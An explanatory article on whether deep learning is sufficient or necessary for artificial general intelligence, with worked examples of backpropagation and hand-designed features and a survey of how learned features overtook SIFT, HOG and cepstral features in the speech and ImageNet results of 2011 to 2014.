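# Is Deep Learning Sufficient or Necessary for Artificial General Intelligence? The Arguments and the Record in Perception

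## What is deep learning, and what would make it sufficient or necessary for AGI?

Deep learning is a method of building software by training neural networks, which are stacks of simple adjustable calculations, on large collections of examples. To make a network recognise cats, a programmer collects and labels pictures, then runs an automatic procedure that adjusts the network until its answers are right. She doesn't have to describe what a cat looks like. The method is decades old, but most researchers ignored it in the late 1990s. Interest returned when deep networks began to outperform other methods at speech recognition and then, in 2012, almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in recognising a thousand kinds of object in photographs. The chatbots of 2026 use deep networks, as do most systems that recognise faces or transcribe speech.

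Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning is enough to build one and whether anyone could build one without it. Much of the disagreement arises because "deep learning", "AGI", "sufficient" and "necessary" each have several meanings in this literature, and choosing a different meaning can reverse the answer.

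### How a network learns

A neural network takes in numbers and gives out numbers. For a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the outputs might be one score for each kind of object. Layers of units connect the inputs to the outputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer feeds the next, and "deep" means that there are several layers. Without the non-linear function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

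The weights settle what the network computes. They start out random, so the first outputs are junk. Training improves them by means of a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, compare the weights to knobs. For each knob, the training procedure works out whether turning it up a tiny amount would raise or lower the loss, and then turns it the way that lowers it. As a formula:

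w ← w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here w is a weight, E is the loss, ∂E/∂w is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and η is a small step size. This method is called gradient descent. In a lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) compared it to walking down a mountain in fog, always taking the steepest way down to reach the village in the valley. In practice, each step uses only a few examples, which makes the direction a bit noisy, so the method is commonly called "stochastic gradient descent".

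A large network has billions of weights, and testing them one at a time would take far too long. Backpropagation uses the chain rule from calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in a single backward pass. For example, suppose a network has two weights, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, and its input is 2. A hidden unit multiplies the input by w₁ to get 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The output unit multiplies that by w₂ to get 3. The target is 1, so the loss E = ½(output − target)² is 2.

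The next step is to work backwards from the loss to find its slope with respect to each weight. The slope for the output is 3 − 1 = 2. The output is w₂ times the hidden value of 1, so the slope for w₂ is 2 × 1 = 2, and the slope for the hidden value is 2 × 3 = 6. The hidden value is w₁ times the input of 2, so the slope for w₁ is 6 × 2 = 12. With a step size of 0.01, w₂ falls from 3 to 2.98 and w₁ from 0.5 to 0.38. The output with the new weights is 0.38 × 2 × 2.98, or about 2.26, and the loss drops from 2 to about 0.8.

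The backward sweep used the error at the output to calculate which way the hidden unit's value should move, without needing a target value for that unit. In this way, the inner layers of a deep network can come to compute useful things that no person specified.

### Features, and why raw pixels are hard to use

Those useful things are called features, which are quantities that a system computes from raw input because they help with a task, such as the presence of an edge, a wheel or a face. A system's representation of an input is the full set of feature values it uses to describe that input.

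Comparing pixels directly is a poor way to tell whether two images show the same thing. Suppose a row of six pixels has one bright stripe, with values 20, 20, 100, 20, 20, 20. If the stripe moves one pixel to the right, the values become 20, 20, 20, 100, 20, 20. A person sees the same stripe, but the two rows differ by 80 in two places. An empty row of six 20s differs from the original in only one place, so by this measure the original is closer to the empty row than to the row with the shifted stripe. Switching on a lamp is even worse, because it changes all six numbers.

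Sound has the same problem. A microphone typically records thousands of air-pressure readings a second. Delaying a pure tone of 500 cycles a second by one thousandth of a second, or half a cycle, changes the sign of every reading, although nobody could hear the difference. In a more realistic example from LeCun and colleagues, two photographs of a Samoyed (a white, wolf-like dog) in different poses and places may have very different pixels, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds may have nearly identical ones. A good representation has to discard the large differences between the two dogs and preserve the small ones between the dog and the wolf.

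An edge filter is about the simplest feature that makes a start on this. It is a grid of nine weights, which the computer lays over a 3×3 patch of the image. It multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath and adds up the results:

```
  filter           patch            products

-1   0   1      20  20  100      -20   0   100
-1   0   1      20  20  100      -20   0   100
-1   0   1      20  20  100      -20   0   100
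```

The products add up to 240, a strong response, because the patch goes from dark on the left to bright on the right. On a patch where every pixel is 100, the left and right columns cancel and the total is 0. On the mirror image of the original patch, from bright to dark, the total is −240, which ReLU turns into 0. And if a lamp adds 50 to every pixel, so that each row reads 70, 70, 150, the total is still 240. All nine raw numbers changed and the feature did not. (It isn't perfect. If the light doubles every value, the response doubles too.)

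A convolutional network, the type that won ImageNet in 2012, slides the same small filter over the whole image and records the response at each position. LeCun and colleagues explain that the filter is reused because a pattern that can appear in one part of an image can appear anywhere. When the pattern moves, the response moves with it, and a later layer can pool neighbouring responses so that the exact position matters less.

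A person chose the nine weights in this edge filter, so it is a hand-designed feature. If the weights had started as random numbers and gradient descent had set them, the filter would be a learned feature. The arithmetic is the same either way. The first layers of networks trained on photographs typically end up as detectors for edges at various angles, so training tends to produce filters like those engineers had already designed by hand.

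Learning matters most for high-level features, such as "there is a face here", because nobody knows how to write a formula for one from scratch. Such a feature corresponds to something in the world and changes little with lighting, position or, in speech, the speaker, whereas an edge detector responds to faces, chairs and shadows alike. In a deep network, the second layer combines edges into small motifs, later layers combine motifs into parts of objects, and the last layers combine parts into whole objects. A tutorial by LeCun and Ranzato (2013) describes high-level features as more global and more invariant than low-level ones, which many categories share.

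### What counts as AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" is newer than the goal it describes. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 and Shane Legg coined it again, independently, in 2001. People have since defined it in quite different ways.

The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's Charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On this definition, how much perception matters depends on the labour market. A system that only reads and writes might qualify if desk work makes up most of the value, but it would need at least vision if nursing, plumbing and driving weigh heavily. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of an agreement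 between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would arrive once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This is an odd measure of AGI, because profits depend on pricing and competition as much as on intelligence. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis from a future AGI towards the present.

Other definitions use cognitive tests. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult on ten abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. Vision and hearing are two of the ten, so a system that can neither see nor hear cannot score above 80%. GPT-4 scored 27%, with no points for vision or hearing. GPT-5 scored 57%, with 4 points out of 10 for vision, 6 for hearing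 and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, including perception, and would compare a system with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They judge only what a system accomplishes, not how, so their framework cannot rule deep learning in or out in advance.

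In Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine must walk into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee, which requires sight, touch and a body. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) treats whether to include physical tasks as a choice of values and points out that they are no harder to specify than mental ones. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework holds that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't a requirement.

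*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) draws a further distinction, between definitions of AGI that require an AI to be able to do tasks out of the box and those that require it to be able to learn them. This matters for deep learning in particular because developers usually freeze a network's weights once training ends. Such a network might do many tasks well but still do badly on a test of how quickly it learns new skills and whether it retains them.

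It is hard to dispute that the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition it considers, the claim passed under the one based on performance, failed under three others, and was undecided under the economic one for lack of evidence about replaced labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution.

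For a question about deep learning and perception, the most useful definition of AGI is a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. This definition includes seeing and hearing, but it doesn't make the answer depend on robotic dexterity.

### What "sufficient" could mean

Someone who says that deep learning is enough for AGI could be making any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

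1. Some deep network could implement AGI. That is, weights exist that would make a network of finite size behave like one.
2. Training could find that network with data and computation that people could actually obtain.
3. Scaling the present recipe will do it, meaning more parameters, data and computation with the method much as it is.

The existence claim is the easiest to believe. Mathematicians have shown that a big enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, at least over a bounded range of inputs. Yoshua Bengio gave a less abstract reason in Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning is Human, Through and Through*, that humans "also use some kind of neural nets in their brains". But neither argument establishes how big the network must be or how to find its weights. Goldfeder and colleagues make a similar point in reply to Demis Hassabis and Elon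 Musk, who had defended the generality of the human brain on the ground that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They argue that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. An ability that requires unlimited resources is of little practical use to a brain or a network.

The field has already been wrong once about trainability. LeCun and colleagues recall that in the late 1990s most researchers thought it infeasible to learn useful layers of features with little built-in knowledge, because gradient descent would get stuck in poor solutions that no small change could improve. Large networks rarely get stuck this way. That mistake is a good reason to distrust confident pessimism about training, but it concerned features for recognition, and general intelligence may well be harder to reach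 by training.

The scaling claim is about one method, so a person can reject it and still believe the other two. In *Deep Learning for AI*, the lecture for their 2018 Turing Award, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton list problems still to solve, including learning with little supervision and tasks that people solve by deliberate, step-by-step thought. They expected better deep learning to solve these problems, but scaling is only one way to improve it. The scaling claim is also hard to judge because "the present recipe" keeps changing. Developers of language models began with text prediction and later added training on tasks with checkable answers. If that addition leads to AGI, people will disagree about whether to credit scaling.

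### What "necessary" could mean

"Necessary" is just as loose. On the strict reading, no AGI is possible without deep learning. This looks almost trivially false, because a trained network is a long list of numbers, and a programmer who happened to type in the same list would have the same system without any training. Nobody could actually do that, so the practical reading is more interesting. On that reading, other routes to AGI may exist, but they would all need more data, computation or human labour than anyone could supply. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) counts symbolic, hybrid and "universalist" approaches among the lines of AGI research, and the practical reading is a claim about the resources needed by every approach that doesn't use deep networks.

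The weakest reading is a forecast that the first AGI will use deep learning. If most of the money and trained people are already in deep learning, it may produce AGI first even if there is a cheaper method that no one has discovered.

LeCun and Ranzato showed a picture of Clément Ader's 1897 aeroplane, remarked that feathers and flapping had turned out not to be crucial to flight, and asked what the equivalent of aerodynamics would be for intelligence. In this analogy, someone who thinks deep learning is strictly necessary takes it to be the aerodynamics, while someone who accepts only the forecast can allow that it is inessential, like feathers.

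### Narrow and broad deep learning

The definition of deep learning is also ambiguous, and this causes more confusion than the other ambiguities. The narrow definition covers only gradient-trained networks, while the broad one covers any system that contains them.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one in 2016. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) describes how it works. A policy network suggests promising moves, and a value network estimates how good a position is. Both learned from human experts' games and from enormous numbers of games the program played against itself. A Monte Carlo tree search, a lookahead procedure that people wrote, then uses the two networks to explore how the game might continue and selects the move.

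AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol counts for deep learning or for its critics, depending on the definition. Deep learning alone won on the broad definition but not on the narrow one, because the tree search is not a network and nobody trained it. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) classes the program as a deep learning system, in contrast to the rule-based chess computer Deep Blue, while *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019) says that it "is not a single machine learning system". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that this line of programs was close to what he had been advocating all along, a hybrid with deep learning embedded in a symbolic context.

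The same thing could happen with AGI. Marcus argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning needs other techniques to reach AGI. *Pioneers of deep learning think its future is gonna be lit* (The Next Web, 2021) reported the opposite view from the Turing Award lecture, that deep networks will overcome their shortcomings without help from symbolic AI. These positions conflict only under the narrow definition of deep learning. If the first AGI were a huge network with a hand-written search procedure attached, Marcus would be right, but anyone using the broad definition would still say that deep learning had achieved it. The way people test systems favours the broad definition. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating a whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.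 It is clearer to reserve "deep learning" for the networks and their training, and to call AlphaGo a hybrid system.

Even the people who built the field define deep learning differently at different times. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun (2015), in the conference tutorial *Deep Learning*, defined it as machine learning that learns multiple levels of representation, with no mention of gradients. Their Turing Award lecture includes gradients in its description. The difference would matter if someone achieved AGI with a method that learns layers of features without gradients. That method would be deep learning under the tutorial's definition, but under the lecture's description it would be a successor, and deep learning would not have been necessary for AGI.

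A large language model (LLM) is a deep network that developers train mainly to predict text, often with further training on images, sound and tasks with checkable answers. Most LLMs use the transformer, an architecture that lets a network select which parts of its input to combine. AlphaGo and the network that won ImageNet used deep learning but were not LLMs. If an LLM became an AGI without hand-written components around it, that would show that deep learning is sufficient. A proof that no LLM can become an AGI would still leave open whether other deep networks could. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues hold that language alone is not enough. They favour self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts one part of its unlabelled data from another, and world models, which predict how a situation will change. Developers usually build both with deep networks.

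## How did learned features overtake hand-designed ones in image and speech recognition?

Until about 2012, most programs that recognised objects in photographs worked in two stages. Hand-written formulas turned the pixels into features, and a fairly simple learning algorithm then sorted the images by those features. Speech recognisers divided the work in much the same way. According to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, vision researchers believed, with good reason, that slightly better features or a slightly cleaner dataset improved accuracy far more than any learning algorithm. Whole papers were devoted to proposing new features. Within about three years the belief was out of date, first in speech and then in vision.

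### The older way to recognise images

SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform that David Lowe introduced in 1999, was probably the most influential hand-designed feature. Like the edge filter, it relies on differences between neighbouring pixels. At each pixel, the program subtracts the left neighbour from the right one and the lower neighbour from the upper one. The two differences make an arrow, the gradient, which points towards the brighter side and is longer where brightness changes faster. (As in gradient descent, the gradient is a slope, but here it is the slope of brightness across the image.) If the right neighbour is 100, the left one is 20, and the upper and lower ones are equal, the arrow points right and is 80 long.

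SIFT then summarises the arrows in a patch of 16 × 16 pixels. It divides the patch into 16 cells, sorts the arrows in each cell into eight directions, and adds up the lengths in each direction. This gives eight totals per cell, or 128 numbers in all. Finally, the program scales these numbers so that their squares add up to 1, which produces a descriptor of the patch.

A two-number descriptor shows why this works. Suppose the arrows in a cell add up to 140 pointing right and 50 pointing up. Dividing both totals by √(140² + 50²), which is about 149, gives 0.94 and 0.34. If the edge moves a pixel sideways within the cell, the totals stay the same, because they don't include each arrow's position. Adding 50 to every pixel doesn't change them either, as with the edge filter. If brighter light doubles every pixel value, the totals become 280 and 100, but dividing by the new length gives 0.94 and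 0.34 again, whereas the edge filter's response doubled.

Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs applied the same kind of counting to whole objects in 2005, with histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). Their program divided a pedestrian-sized window into a grid of cells, counted the gradient directions in each cell, and adjusted the totals for the surrounding contrast. The output is roughly like a coarse sketch of an outline. It keeps the object's rough layout, which makes HOG useful for finding where the object is.

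A photograph can yield thousands of SIFT descriptors, but the classifier needs a list of fixed length. One solution was to count "visual words". A clustering algorithm sorts descriptors from many training images into, for example, 1,000 groups of similar ones, and the centre of each group is a visual word. To describe a new photograph, the program replaces each descriptor with the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. The basic version ignores where the descriptors were in the photograph, so a face with the eyes below the mouth gets nearly the same counts as a normal one.

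Fisher vectors keep more of the detail. They replace the groups with bell curves (a Gaussian mixture) and record, for each curve, how far the image's descriptors lie from its centre and how widely they spread. Suppose each descriptor is a single number and a visual word sits at 10. One image has descriptors at 9 and 11, and another has them at 13 and 15. If all four are closest to this word, both images get a count of 2. A Fisher vector would record an average shift of 0 for the first image and 4 for the second, in units that depend on the width of the curve. But the vector is long, with 65,536 entries for 256 curves, 128 numbers in each descriptor and two statistics for each number.

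The last step was a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine. For each category, it multiplied every entry by a weight and added up the results, then chose the category with the highest total. The older pipeline learned these weights through training and found the visual words by clustering, so it did learn a good deal from data. But it had no way to use classification errors to improve the descriptor in the first step. Standard SIFT uses only brightness, so if two species of flower differ only in colour, the descriptor discards that difference and training the classifier cannot recover it.

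### The older way to recognise speech

Speech engineers started by cutting a recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds. The commonest features for a frame were its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which take four steps to compute:

1. Measure the energy of the sound at each frequency with a Fourier transform.
2. Add up the energy within a few dozen bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly like the sensitivity of the ear.
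3. Take the logarithm of each band's energy.
4. Describe the resulting curve as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast, and keep the sizes of the first 13 or so.

The first step solves the problem of the delayed tone, because the delay doesn't change the energy at 500 cycles a second. The later steps use what engineers knew about the voice. The vocal cords make a buzz, and the throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. This shaping multiplies the energy at each frequency by some factor, and the logarithm turns that multiplication into addition. The shape of the mouth bends the curve gently while the pitch of the voice adds fine ripples, so keeping only the slow waves preserves most of what distinguishes vowels and discards most of the pitch.

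Two statistical models then turned the frames into words. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes this arrangement, which most systems still used at the time. A hidden Markov model handled timing. It represented each word as a chain of states, such as the beginning, middle and end of each sound. At every frame it could stay in the same state or move to the next, so a drawn-out vowel took up more frames. A Gaussian mixture model scored how well each frame matched each state, using bell curves fitted to the coefficients of training recordings. A search procedure looked for the sentence with the best combination of these scores and the likelihood of its words following one another.

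Engineers had added many corrections over the years. Smaller speakers have shorter vocal tracts and so higher resonances. Vocal-tract length normalisation compensates by stretching or squeezing the frequency scale. Other methods adjusted the features to each speaker in more general ways. According to *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, such methods made recognition slower and more complicated, and most needed several passes over the recording, which is awkward for something as short as a voice search.

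### Handwritten digits

Neural networks that learned their own image features had existed throughout this period. From 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train convolutional networks to read handwritten digits directly from pixels. Their best-known version, LeNet-5 of 1998, had about 60,000 weights.

Success with digits did not convince many vision researchers that the method would work for photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), the paper behind the ImageNet victory, says that a few tens of thousands of labelled examples are enough for a simple task such as digits, but that objects in realistic settings vary much more, and labelled collections large enough to cover that variation had only just appeared. In a prologue to a later reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading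 vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This is the winners' account, though it fits what the textbook chapter reports about the field's priorities. They also concede that the networks of the 1980s fell short of what their advocates had promised, which they blame on too little labelled data and far too little computation.

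### Deep networks on the telephone

The first big win on a hard, established benchmark came in speech. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, kept the hidden Markov model and replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network. They tested it on recorded phone calls between people, which are harder to transcribe than dictation. The old system had a word error rate of 27.4%, and the new one reduced it to 18.5%. (The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words actually spoken.)

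The replacement takes one small piece of arithmetic. A network trained to classify frames gives the probability of each state given the sound, while the hidden Markov model needs to know how well the sound fits each state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

fit of sound to state = (probability of state given sound ÷ overall frequency of state) × constant

Suppose the network gives state A a probability of 0.02 and state B a probability of 0.05, and that A makes up 0.1% of all speech and B makes up 1%. Dividing each probability by the state's share of speech gives 20 for A and 5 for B. The sound therefore fits A better, and B is more probable only because it is more common.

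A second 2011 paper, Seide, Li and colleagues' *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, shows where the improvement came from. Each row below makes one change to the row above it. The test callers do not appear in the 309 hours of training calls.

| System | Parameters (millions) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 | 27.4% |
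| Network with one hidden layer, one frame at a time | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| Ten neighbouring frames added to the input | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Same number of parameters spread over seven hidden layers | 45.1 | 19.6% |
| Training labels re-aligned with the deep network's help | 45.1 | 18.6% |
| About two thirds of the weights set to zero | 15.2 | 18.5% |

A shallow network that took one frame of audio at a time as input performed worse than the system it was meant to replace. Going from one hidden layer to seven, with the number of parameters unchanged, accounted for 6.1 of the 8.9 points by which the error rate finally fell. Making the single layer much wider helped far less. On a separate set of development calls, a network with one layer of 16,000 units had an error rate of 22.1%, compared with 22.4% for the ordinary shallow network and 17.1% for the seven-layer network.

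Seide and colleagues also tested how much of the older feature engineering the deep network made redundant. Vocal-tract length normalisation cut the Gaussian system's errors by 9% on the development calls, but the deep network's by only 2%. They had not expected this, and concluded that the network had largely learned to ignore differences in vocal-tract length. Another hand-built step, which compressed 52 input features to 39, cut the Gaussian system's errors by 8% but did not improve the deep network's results. Feature engineering still helped the deep network on the main test calls, where vocal-tract normalisation removed 5% of its errors and a further adjustment to each speaker removed another 4%, bringing the error rate down to 16.9%.

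Speech recognition in 2011 still relied on hand-designed features, although people sometimes describe this change as their defeat. The network took perceptual linear prediction features as input rather than raw sound. Engineers had designed these features, like the closely related cepstral coefficients, around human hearing. The hidden Markov model still handled the timing. The network replaced the Gaussian mixtures and several of the corrections built up around them.

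Seide and colleagues also report relative improvements of 22–28% on four other sets of recordings, including voicemail and teleconferences. In the 2012 overview by Hinton and colleagues, four research groups all report that deep networks outperformed Gaussian mixtures, sometimes by a large margin. In the abstract of his talk *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2013), Seide reports that the error reduction on phone calls had passed 40%, and calls this arguably the largest gain from any single technology in speech recognition.

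### Faces and cats without labels

The speech networks learned from recordings with transcripts. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) asked whether a network could learn to detect an object such as a face from unlabelled images. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines for three days. The network had nine layers, arranged in three rounds of filtering, pooling and evening out contrast.

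Without labels, the loss has to come from the images themselves. Each stage had to encode its input in such a way that it could rebuild the input from the code, and it paid a penalty for strong responses:

loss = reconstruction error + 0.1 × total size of the pooled responses

The first term stops the network from discarding information. The second pushes it to represent each image with few active groups of features, and to group features that tend to occur together.

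To find out what the units had learned, Le and colleagues showed the network 37,000 test pictures, of which 13,026 were faces. They tried 20 thresholds for each unit and measured how well it separated faces from everything else. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, but answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%. The best of 100,000 simple filters made from patches of the training images, a fairer comparison, scored 74%, and the best unit in the same network before training scored 67%. Other units detected human bodies with 76.7% accuracy and cat faces with 74.8%, while the best simple filters scored about 68% on each.

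Labels did play a small part, because the researchers used the labelled test pictures to choose the best unit and its threshold, which inflates the score somewhat. The simple filters had the same advantage, though, so it doesn't explain the gap. The most convincing evidence that the face unit came from seeing faces is a control experiment in which Le and colleagues used existing face-detection software to remove every training image with a detectable face, then trained the network again. The best unit now scored 72.5%, no better than a simple filter, so the architecture alone would not have produced the face unit. The original result was still a long way from a usable face detector, but it showed that a high-level feature could form without anyone labelling it in the training images.

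They then trained the network further, with labels, to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. With about 22,000 categories, it was right 15.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier method. With about 10,000 categories, it scored 19.2%, compared with 16.7% for Fisher vectors, which are hand-designed features. When they skipped the YouTube stage and started from random weights, the network scored 13.6% on the larger set of categories and 16.1% on the smaller one. So on the smaller set, a billion-connection network trained only on labelled images did slightly worse than hand-designed features.

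### The ImageNet contest of 2012

The contest that settled the matter for most vision researchers took place later that year. Every team received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and had to label 150,000 new photographs. A program could make five guesses for each one, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the convolutional network now called AlexNet. It has 60 million weights and five convolutional layers, followed by three layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. Its inputs were the red, green and blue values of the pixels, and the only preparation was to resize and crop each image and subtract the average. The entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, with 26.2%, averaged the predictions of several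 classifiers that used Fisher vectors.

The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million images. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that a single network trained only on the contest's images had an error of 18.2%, and that five such networks averaged together had 16.4%. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, so the closest comparison is 16.4% with 26.2%. This reduces the gap from 10.9 points to 9.8, which is still very large by the standards of the contest. On the 2010 edition's images, the best published work after that contest had improved on the winning entry by only 2.5 points, from 28.2% to 25.7%. AlexNet reduced the error to 17.0%.

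Training turned the 96 filters of the network's first layer into the usual edge detectors and also into detectors for blobs of colour, which SIFT ignores. The last hidden layer represented each photograph as 4,096 numbers. When Krizhevsky and colleagues searched for training images with similar values, a photograph of a dog or an elephant brought up others of the same animal in quite different poses, although the pixels were very different. LeCun's Samoyed example requires this ability to match animals across poses.

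Before AlexNet won ImageNet, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had won four image competitions with a convolutional network between May 2011 and September 2012. But ImageNet was bigger and more varied than those competitions, and AlexNet competed there against the strongest hand-designed features of the day.

### One network's features on other tasks

A network that wins a contest in naming objects might have learned features that are useful only for the contest's 1,000 categories. The natural test was to take a trained network, discard its final layer, and use the remaining features in place of SIFT or HOG on a different problem.

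R-CNN, a system that Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley described in 2013, replaced hand-designed features with learned ones in detection, where a program has to find each object and draw a box around it. The leading detectors of the time were part-based. They slid a HOG template of the whole object across the image, along with smaller templates for parts such as wheels or heads, and let each part shift a little with a penalty to the score. R-CNN instead used a separate program to propose about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. It squeezed each region to a standard size, passed it through a network trained on ImageNet, and gave the resulting features to a linear classifier.

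*CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, 2014) reports R-CNN's scores on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark in mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. R-CNN scored 46.2 with unmodified ImageNet features, about 10% better than the previous best, and further training on the benchmark's own images raised this to 53.1. The region proposals and the classifier were still separate components, so this last improvement comes from adjusting the features to the task, which nobody could do with HOG.

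Razavian and colleagues ran the broadest test. They took OverFeat, a publicly available network similar to AlexNet, and used 4,096 numbers from one of its later layers as features for tasks that were progressively less like naming ImageNet objects. They did not retrain the network, and for the recognition tasks they added only a linear classifier. The table compares their results with the best method they list that did not use network features. The scales differ between rows, but higher is always better.

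| Task | Best without network features | Network features, plain | Network features, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in everyday photographs | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| 200 bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Attributes of people, such as hats and glasses | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |
| Finding the same Paris building | 78.2 | 49.5 | 79.5 |
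| Finding the same Oxford building | 81.7 | 32.2 | 68.0 |
| Finding the same sculpture | 45.4 | 24.1 | 42.3 |

"Augmented" means they made extra versions of the images, for example by cropping and rotating them, and processed the features further. In the last three rows, it also includes comparing the images piece by piece.

The title calls these features an "astounding baseline", and for the first five rows that seems fair. The rival methods were highly tuned, and some used information that the network features lacked. The best rival bird classifier learned from annotations marking each bird's parts, and the best rival flower classifier first separated the flower from its background. But on scenes, birds and flowers, the network features lost until augmentation was added, so some of the credit for those wins belongs to the augmentation. Razavian and colleagues did not test how much augmentation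 would have helped the older features.

The retrieval results are weaker. Finding another photograph of the same building is the sort of matching problem for which Lowe designed SIFT, and on the Oxford buildings the older methods were still ahead by almost 14 points. Those methods had tuned their visual vocabularies on similar pictures, whereas OverFeat had learned to treat all members of a category alike. A feature that ignores the difference between two Gothic towers is useful for recognising towers and no help in telling them apart. (Uses in which hand-designed features survive are a subject of their own.)

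### What caused the gain?

By 2012, learned features had several new advantages. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* describes AlexNet as a scaled-up LeNet and credits its success to a dataset of a million labelled images, fast graphics processors, and better training methods. The description is fair, since LeNet-5 had much the same structure and a thousandth as many weights. But it doesn't show how much each of the three advantages contributed, or whether depth deserves separate credit.

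The amount of data cannot explain why AlexNet beat its rivals, because they had the same 1.2 million images. Two of its seven networks were also trained on extra images, but this reduced the error by only 1.1 percentage points. The speech results are even clearer. Seide and colleagues' best Gaussian system had about seven times as much training data as their deep network, and it also adapted to each speaker and made several passes over each recording. The deep network had none of these advantages, yet its error rate was 18.5%, compared with 18.6% for the Gaussian system.

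A large dataset was nevertheless a precondition. AlexNet had 60 million weights and overfitted badly even on 1.2 million images, which means it began to memorise the training pictures instead of learning what they had in common. A network of this size would probably have failed on the earlier datasets, which held a few tens of thousands of images. Systems with hand-designed features have far fewer quantities to learn from data, which is an advantage when labelled examples are scarce. ImageNet removed most of that advantage, but only the team with a large network could benefit.

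The evidence for depth is stronger in speech than in the AlexNet paper. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of the middle layers raised the first-guess error rate by about 2 percentage points, even though each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the weights. They concluded that depth was important. But a convolutional layer applies its few weights at every position in the image, so removing one also removes a lot of computation, which might have caused the loss in accuracy. *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (2014) addresses this objection by holding computation fixed, so that a deeper network must have narrower layers or smaller filters. Added depth still improved accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy stopped improving or even fell, including when layers were added without shrinking the others. Together with the speech experiment, which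 held the number of parameters fixed, this makes it hard to dismiss the benefit of depth as a side effect of size, though it leaves open why depth helps.

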